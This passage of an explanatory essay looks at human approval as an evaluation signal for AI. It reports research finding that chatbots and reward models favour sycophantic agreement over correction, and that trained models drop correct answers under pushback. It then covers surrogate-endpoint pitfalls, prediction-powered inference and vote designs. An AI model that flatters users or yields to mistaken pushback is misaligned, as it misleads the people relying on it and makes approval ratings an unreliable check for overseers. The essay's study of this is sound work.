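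These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. In the imagined conflicts, the evidence that participants were in the wrong was itself a verdict by Reddit users. In the live chats, no one had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The effects were also smaller in the live chats, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts.

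The researchers chose how the chatbots behaved, so the experiments show how sycophancy affects people, not what causes it. But the sycophantic chatbot in the live chats endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 of these models with people who had answered requests for advice. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often on average. When the Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

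### Do raters prefer agreement to correction?

Paid raters have less reason than users to enjoy flattery, because it is directed at someone else. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they still reward it. The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness, noting how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

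The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated replies to a user who believed each one. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices, scored a sycophantic reply higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure makes the reward model look worse than it was, because the correction gave no explanation, while the sycophantic reply was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually gave the higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

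Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They couldn't look anything up, so they probably made some of their choices out of ignorance rather than a preference for agreement. Either way, a reward model trained on those choices would learn to reward some false answers.

These results are old, but reward models still show the problem. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The pattern was similar across different kinds of reward model.

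They also calculated how this affects training. Suppose every agreeing reply to a question scores *d* points higher than every correction. Training with strength β then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β*d*). If the model agreed with the mistake 20% of the time before training and β*d* is 1, it will agree about 40% of the time afterwards. If corrections score *d* points higher instead, agreement falls to about 8%. When agreement has the advantage but the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, the rate rises to only about 2.7%.

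To test this, Shapira and colleagues divided the questions by whether replies that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher than replies that didn't. They then used a reward model to pick the best of several new replies to each question. When the reward model had more replies to choose from, the chosen reply agreed with the mistake more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The scores used to divide the questions came from a different model's replies, so the division predicted results for replies it was not based on.

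After full reinforcement learning, a model agreed with mistakes more often than the version before it, even though corrections scored higher than agreement on most questions. That can happen if agreement rises sharply on a minority of questions but has little room to fall on the rest. The evidence covers only public reward models, and the private ones at leading companies may be better or worse.

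### How much comes from approval?

Sycophancy has other sources too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 versions of openly available models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, which had only learned to predict text. Others had also gone through *supervised fine-tuning*, where a model imitates example answers, and some of those had then been trained on choices between answers.

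Adding a false suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", moved every base model towards the suggested answer. A professor's opinion moved the models more than an unreliable stranger's. Models therefore learn some deference from ordinary text, before anyone has rated their answers.

The researchers then let each model answer and told it, without giving a reason, that they didn't think the answer was right. The base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. All the versions with further training abandoned correct answers more often than their base models did, even at equal levels of confidence. The released versions still abandoned between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence answers.

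This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Training on choices between answers then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models but increased it in the OLMo 2 family. The study can't show which training examples caused the difference, and it used multiple-choice questions and models far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Still, a developer can't assume that a sycophantic model learned the habit from votes, or that removing votes from training would eliminate it.

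Counting changed answers can also be misleading. Further training made the models much more certain, so a suggestion in the question changed fewer answers even though it pushed the models just as hard. Yao and colleagues point out that this certainty makes wrong answers harder to change as well as right ones. A model that rarely gives in to users may therefore be more certain rather than better at judging who is right.

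### When training on approval helps

Training on approval has also made models more accurate. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on people's choices, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. When there were more answers to pick from, the selected ones were less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a mistake about who had written a poem. The researchers checked the selected answers against the correct ones, so the measured improvement didn't depend on whether people liked them.

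The result varied with how the reward model was used. During reinforcement learning with the same reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to praise arguments that users said they liked. The two experiments started from different models and used different prompts, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the difference.

Selecting replies for approval can also reduce sycophancy without eliminating it. In another test, the researchers told a model to agree with users' misconceptions, then compared ways of picking the best of 4,096 replies. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies picked by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred the truth. Picking replies at random did worse than either method.

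Two measures that don't depend on approval also improved. Moderate selection with reward models raised accuracy on school mathematics problems, and in Tülu 3, training on preferences made the model less likely to abandon correct answers.

The helpful and harmful cases differ partly in whether raters can recognise a better answer. Crowdworkers were more likely to choose the truthful answer when a misconception was easy to see through. People judging long passages in three minutes couldn't check the arguments, so training rewarded answers that sounded right. More time might have made their approval a much better signal.

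Raters also need to want the better answer. A person who can tell that a chatbot is taking their side may still reward it for doing so. A customer may give a bad rating to a message saying that their booking failed, even though they need to know. For requests like this, a rating collected a week later could be more informative than an immediate one, because by then the customer will have tried to use the booking.

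The effect also depends on what information the model has about the person giving the rating. A model trained on anonymous raters' choices can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share, but one trained on its users' feedback can learn to treat a few users differently, as in the simulated counselling sessions. Using paid raters avoids that problem, but they know less about what the user needs.

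Finally, the effect of training on approval depends on what else the developer rewards. Thumbs-up data can help a model choose the clearer of two correct answers, provided that correctness is rewarded enough to keep a wrong answer from scoring higher because users like it. According to OpenAI, the primary reward signal had prevented this until the April update weakened that signal.

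## How can an evaluator check and correct an approval label?

OpenAI learned that its approval tests were misleading only after it released the April 2025 update. An evaluator can look for this kind of problem earlier by measuring the outcome itself for a small share of the rated texts. Those measurements show how reliable approval is as a label, and the evaluator can use them to correct some of the label's errors.

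### A check in five steps

Suppose a developer has 5,000 AI-written arguments for a higher tobacco tax. Outside raters have scored each one for persuasiveness, and the developer wants to know whether the scores can be used to measure how much the arguments actually persuade people.

1. State the construct and who the text has to affect. "Persuasive" could mean many things, but "raises support for the tax a week later among adults who oppose it" specifies an outcome, a time and a group of people.
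2. Pick some of the arguments at random and measure that outcome for each, using a control group.
3. Correlate average ratings with average effects across arguments, because a correlation across people can't show which argument is better. To compare models, correlate across models.
4. Find out what else predicts the ratings, such as an argument's length, its posting time or whether raters already agreed with it.
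5. Train or select on the ratings, then repeat the check on what the resulting system writes.

The evaluator has to choose the arguments at random, because testing only the top-rated ones would make the correlation look much weaker than it is across all 5,000, and testing only the best-rated and worst-rated ones would make it look stronger.

Measuring outcomes costs the most. Tappin and Hewitt put the cost of one survey respondent at about $0.75. The developer would need about 120 arguments to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.25 from zero, even if the experiment measured every effect perfectly. With 400 readers per argument, that comes to 48,000 readers and $36,000, before paying for a control group or a follow-up a week later.

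The estimates would also be imprecise. With 400 readers, an argument's estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.05 standard deviations. Tappin and Hewitt think the effects of health messages typically vary by less than that, about 0.04. If the effects of tobacco arguments vary as little, the reliability of the estimates is only about 0.39. Also asking readers for their opinion beforehand would raise it to about 0.77 without adding readers, assuming answers before and after reading correlate at 0.9. A true correlation of 0.25 would then appear as 0.22 instead of 0.16.

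The fourth step needs care because a feature that raises ratings may also make the text better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that people had scored for quality. Human scores correlated strongly with length (0.79), so removing the effect of length made an AI judge worse at finding the best summaries. The correction helped only on data where the correct ranking didn't reflect the judge's preferences in presentation. Arena's style control could also remove differences that reflect real quality.

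Outcomes can show whether a correction is justified. The developer can fit

effect = *a* + *b* × rating + *c* × length

to the arguments with measured effects. If *c* is negative, longer arguments persuade less than shorter ones with the same rating, so raters are giving length too much credit. If *c* is close to zero, there is little reason to correct for it. The same regression works for posting time. To check for agreement, the developer can ask raters for their own view of the tax before they read anything, then see whether ratings from supporters or from opponents better predict the effects.

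The fifth step matters because selecting for high ratings can break a relationship that holds in ordinary texts, as it did in the example of overconfident answers. The developer could repeatedly pick the highest-rated argument from sets of 1, 10 and 100 new arguments, and measure the average effect for each set size. If the ratings keep rising after the effect peaks, the peak is the point at which to stop selecting.

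### Why a correlated substitute can mislead

Medical researchers also often measure a substitute, called a *surrogate endpoint*, because a trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years. Blood pressure and tumour size are examples. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict standard under which a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true endpoint.

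In practice, this requires the surrogate to predict the true endpoint and to "capture" the treatment's whole relationship with it. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the true endpoint. For an AI evaluation, the treatment is the choice of model, the surrogate is approval and the true endpoint is the outcome. The condition is then

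P(outcome | approval, model) = P(outcome | approval)

Answers with the same approval should lead to equally good outcomes, whichever model wrote them. An invented comparison shows what can happen when they don't.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a thumbs-up | 60% | 80% |
| Tasks completed after a thumbs-up | 80% | 70% |
| Tasks completed without a thumbs-up | 40% | 20% |
| All tasks completed | 64% | 60% |

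A thumbs-up predicts success for both models, and even more strongly for the new one. An evaluator who applied the old model's completion rates to the new model's thumbs-up would expect users to complete 72% of tasks (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%), but they complete only 60%, fewer than with the old model. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that people approved a larger share of wrong outputs after training than before it.

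*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves a surrogate that goes along with better outcomes, but makes the outcomes worse. The standard example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, people with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed the beats to save lives. A randomised trial then tested two of these drugs against a placebo in 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

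*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) points out that meeting Prentice's standard doesn't rule out the paradox. A higher surrogate value must also never mean a worse outcome. Suppose outcomes depend only on approval, but improve as approval rises to a certain level and get worse beyond it. A new model could then raise average approval but leave users worse off by pushing many answers past that level.

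The standard is also too demanding for most real surrogates. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes it as very high and probably unrealistic. A more practical approach is to check across many past trials whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the true endpoint. Statisticians call this *trial-level surrogacy*, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies it to language models. A developer could record how much each past update changed approval and task completion, then check how well the change in approval predicts the change in task completion. But few developers have measured both for enough updates.

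Companies that sell through chatbots can check scores against sales, which they already record. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores for sales conversations with whether customers bought anything, and found that high-quality conversations didn't necessarily lead to sales. Sales are a good measure of the outcome for the seller, but not always for the customer.

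### Correcting many labels with a few outcomes

An evaluator who has measured some outcomes can combine them with a much larger set of approval labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists with a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions, but approval labels can replace the predictions.

Suppose the evaluator has outcomes and approval for *n* texts, and approval alone for *N* others. The estimate of the average outcome is

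estimate = *Y* + λ(*F*ₙₑw − *F*)

Here *Y* and *F* are the average outcome and average approval of the *n* texts, *F*ₙₑw is the average approval of the *N* others, and λ is a weight. If the *n* texts happened to be more popular than the others, they were probably also somewhat better, so the formula lowers the estimate.

In an invented example, a developer follows up with 500 users and finds that 62% completed their task. Of these 500, 72% had given a thumbs-up, compared with 70% of 10,000 other users. With a weight of 0.5 on the difference between the thumbs-up rates, the estimated completion rate is 62 + 0.5 × (70 − 72), or 61%. A developer who treated a thumbs-up as success would have reported 70%.

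The estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, even if approval is badly biased, because both groups share the bias and subtraction removes it. A good weight makes the estimate more precise. If σ*ʏ* and σ*ꜰ* are the standard deviations of outcomes and approval, and ρ is their correlation, then the variance of the estimate is

(σ*ʏ*² − 2λρσ*ʏ*σ*ꜰ*)/*n* + λ²σ*ꜰ*²(1/*n* + 1/*N*)

This is smallest when λ = ρσ*ʏ* / (σ*ꜰ*(1 + *n*/*N*)), and it then equals

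(σ*ʏ*²/*n*) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*))

The term σ*ʏ*²/*n* is the variance from using the outcomes alone. When approval labels far outnumber outcomes, *n*/*N* is close to zero, and the variance falls by a fraction ρ².

| Correlation between approval and outcome | Fall in variance | Outcomes needed to match 1,000 without approval labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 938 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 510 |
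| 0.85 | 72% | 278 |

With a million free upvotes, the evaluator would need 62 fewer measurements out of 1,000 at a correlation of 0.25, and 722 fewer at 0.85. The correlation has to be calculated across the same units that the evaluator is averaging over, so a figure for messages doesn't apply to an average over users.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that no other unbiased method can do better when outcomes and labels are both yes-or-no and the evaluator knows nothing else about the texts. They also proved that if a rater agrees with the truth no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5, so approval can at best double the effective size of the outcome sample. They wrote mainly about AI judges but noted that the limits also apply to crowdworkers.

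Their results also show why a high rate of agreement between raters and outcomes isn't enough. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a careless rater approves 90% of its answers at random. The rater's verdicts match the truth 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their correlation with the truth is zero, so the approvals give no information about which answers are right.

With very few outcomes, the method can give a worse estimate than the outcomes alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) introduced the adjustable weight in *PPI++* and wrote that the resulting intervals "always improve" on those from outcomes alone, which is true for large samples. In small samples, the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few outcomes. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the method then helps only if the correlation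 exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of outcomes. At a correlation of 0.25, that means more than 18 outcomes. Using the same outcomes to choose the weight and calculate the estimate can also make the reported margin of error too small. Splitting the sample fixes this but raises the minimum to more than 36 outcomes.

The method also becomes unreliable if only satisfied users answer the follow-up, because the 500 no longer represent the 10,000 and the formula can't remove the difference. It corrects an average, such as a model's completion rate, but doesn't show which thumbs-up were mistaken. A developer who wants a better reward model has to train it on outcomes, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with changes in belief.

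### Changing how people vote

A site can collect votes that need less correction by displaying comments in random order and hiding their scores until people have voted. This removes the advantages of early posting and a high score. Random order makes readers go through more dull comments, but the site could limit this by using it for only some visitors and taking labels from their votes alone.

Those labels would be noisier. Suppose 1,000 visitors each read 10 random comments out of 200, so each comment gets about 50 readers. A comment that 15% of readers would upvote gets 7.5 votes on average, and one that 10% would upvote gets 5. The less popular comment would get at least as many votes as the other roughly a quarter of the time. Random order also doesn't correct for readers who upvote whatever they already believe or whatever sounds confident.

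The discussion forum LessWrong added a second vote to comments in 2022 to separate approval from agreement, and the Effective Altruism Forum also adopted it. Readers use one vote to show how much they value a comment and the other to show whether they agree with it, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Each vote has five settings, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and only the approval vote counts towards karma.

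Some LessWrong users welcomed separate votes for value and agreement, while others found it tiring to make two judgements about every comment. One expected the two votes to usually match anyway. That is plausible, because a halo effect could lead readers who like a comment to mark that they agree with it. Totals can also be hard to interpret. If a comment has +8 for value and −9 for agreement, the same people may have valued it and disagreed with it, or different groups may have cast the two sets of votes.

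An evaluator with access to individual votes could count only the upvotes from readers who also marked that they disagreed with the comment. Even these upvotes wouldn't show persuasion, because neither vote records whether the comment changed the reader's mind.

*Experiment*, an earlier proposal on LessWrong, would have counted only votes from the other side of a debate. It was based on the idea that likes reward people for telling an audience what it already believes, while replies reward provocation. In LessWrong's data, articles with −1 karma averaged about 20 comments, compared with about 9 for articles with +1 karma.

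Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of a minimum wage read two arguments for it. The first gets upvotes from 90 supporters and 5 opponents, and the second from 50 supporters and 20 opponents. The first argument ranks higher by ordinary karma, 95 to 70, but the second ranks higher if we count only opponents' votes, 20 to 5. Opponents' votes are probably a better guide to which argument might change minds.

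The proposal invited people to submit and rate arguments about school vouchers, immigration and the minimum wage, but it gave no results. The method would discard perhaps half of the votes and require readers to declare a position first. Some readers might lie about their side or upvote their opponents' weakest arguments. A commenter also objected that most discussions don't have two clear sides.

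### Support from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, doesn't need anyone to declare a side. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X displays a note only if it wins support from people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings. At the core of the published algorithm is a model of each rating:

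rating ≈ average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings. If viewpoint and slant can explain a note's support, the algorithm gives the note little credit for helpfulness.

In a simplified example, 800 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 200 have a viewpoint of −1. Note A is supported by 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, while note B is supported by 65% of each. Overall, 74% of raters support A and 65% support B. But A's ratings fit a base level of 50% with a slant of 40 points, and B's fit a base level of 65% with no slant, so the algorithm ranks B higher.

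Some evidence suggests that the notes X displays are accurate. In a *JAMA* study, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. About half cited highly credible sources. Accuracy may be lower on subjects with less good evidence to cite. Without a comparison with notes that X didn't display, we also can't tell how much of the accuracy is due to the algorithm and how much to careful volunteers.

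Requiring broad support also keeps many accurate notes from being displayed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X didn't show an accurate note to all users on 74% of the posts. A developer who treated every undisplayed note as unhelpful would mislabel many accurate ones.

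Using this approach for chatbot answers would require raters with a long enough history to reveal their viewpoints, which a crowdworker hired for an afternoon doesn't have. It would also leave in place any bias shared by people with different viewpoints. If both sides trust confident writing or hold the same false belief, the algorithm treats their agreement as a sign of helpfulness.
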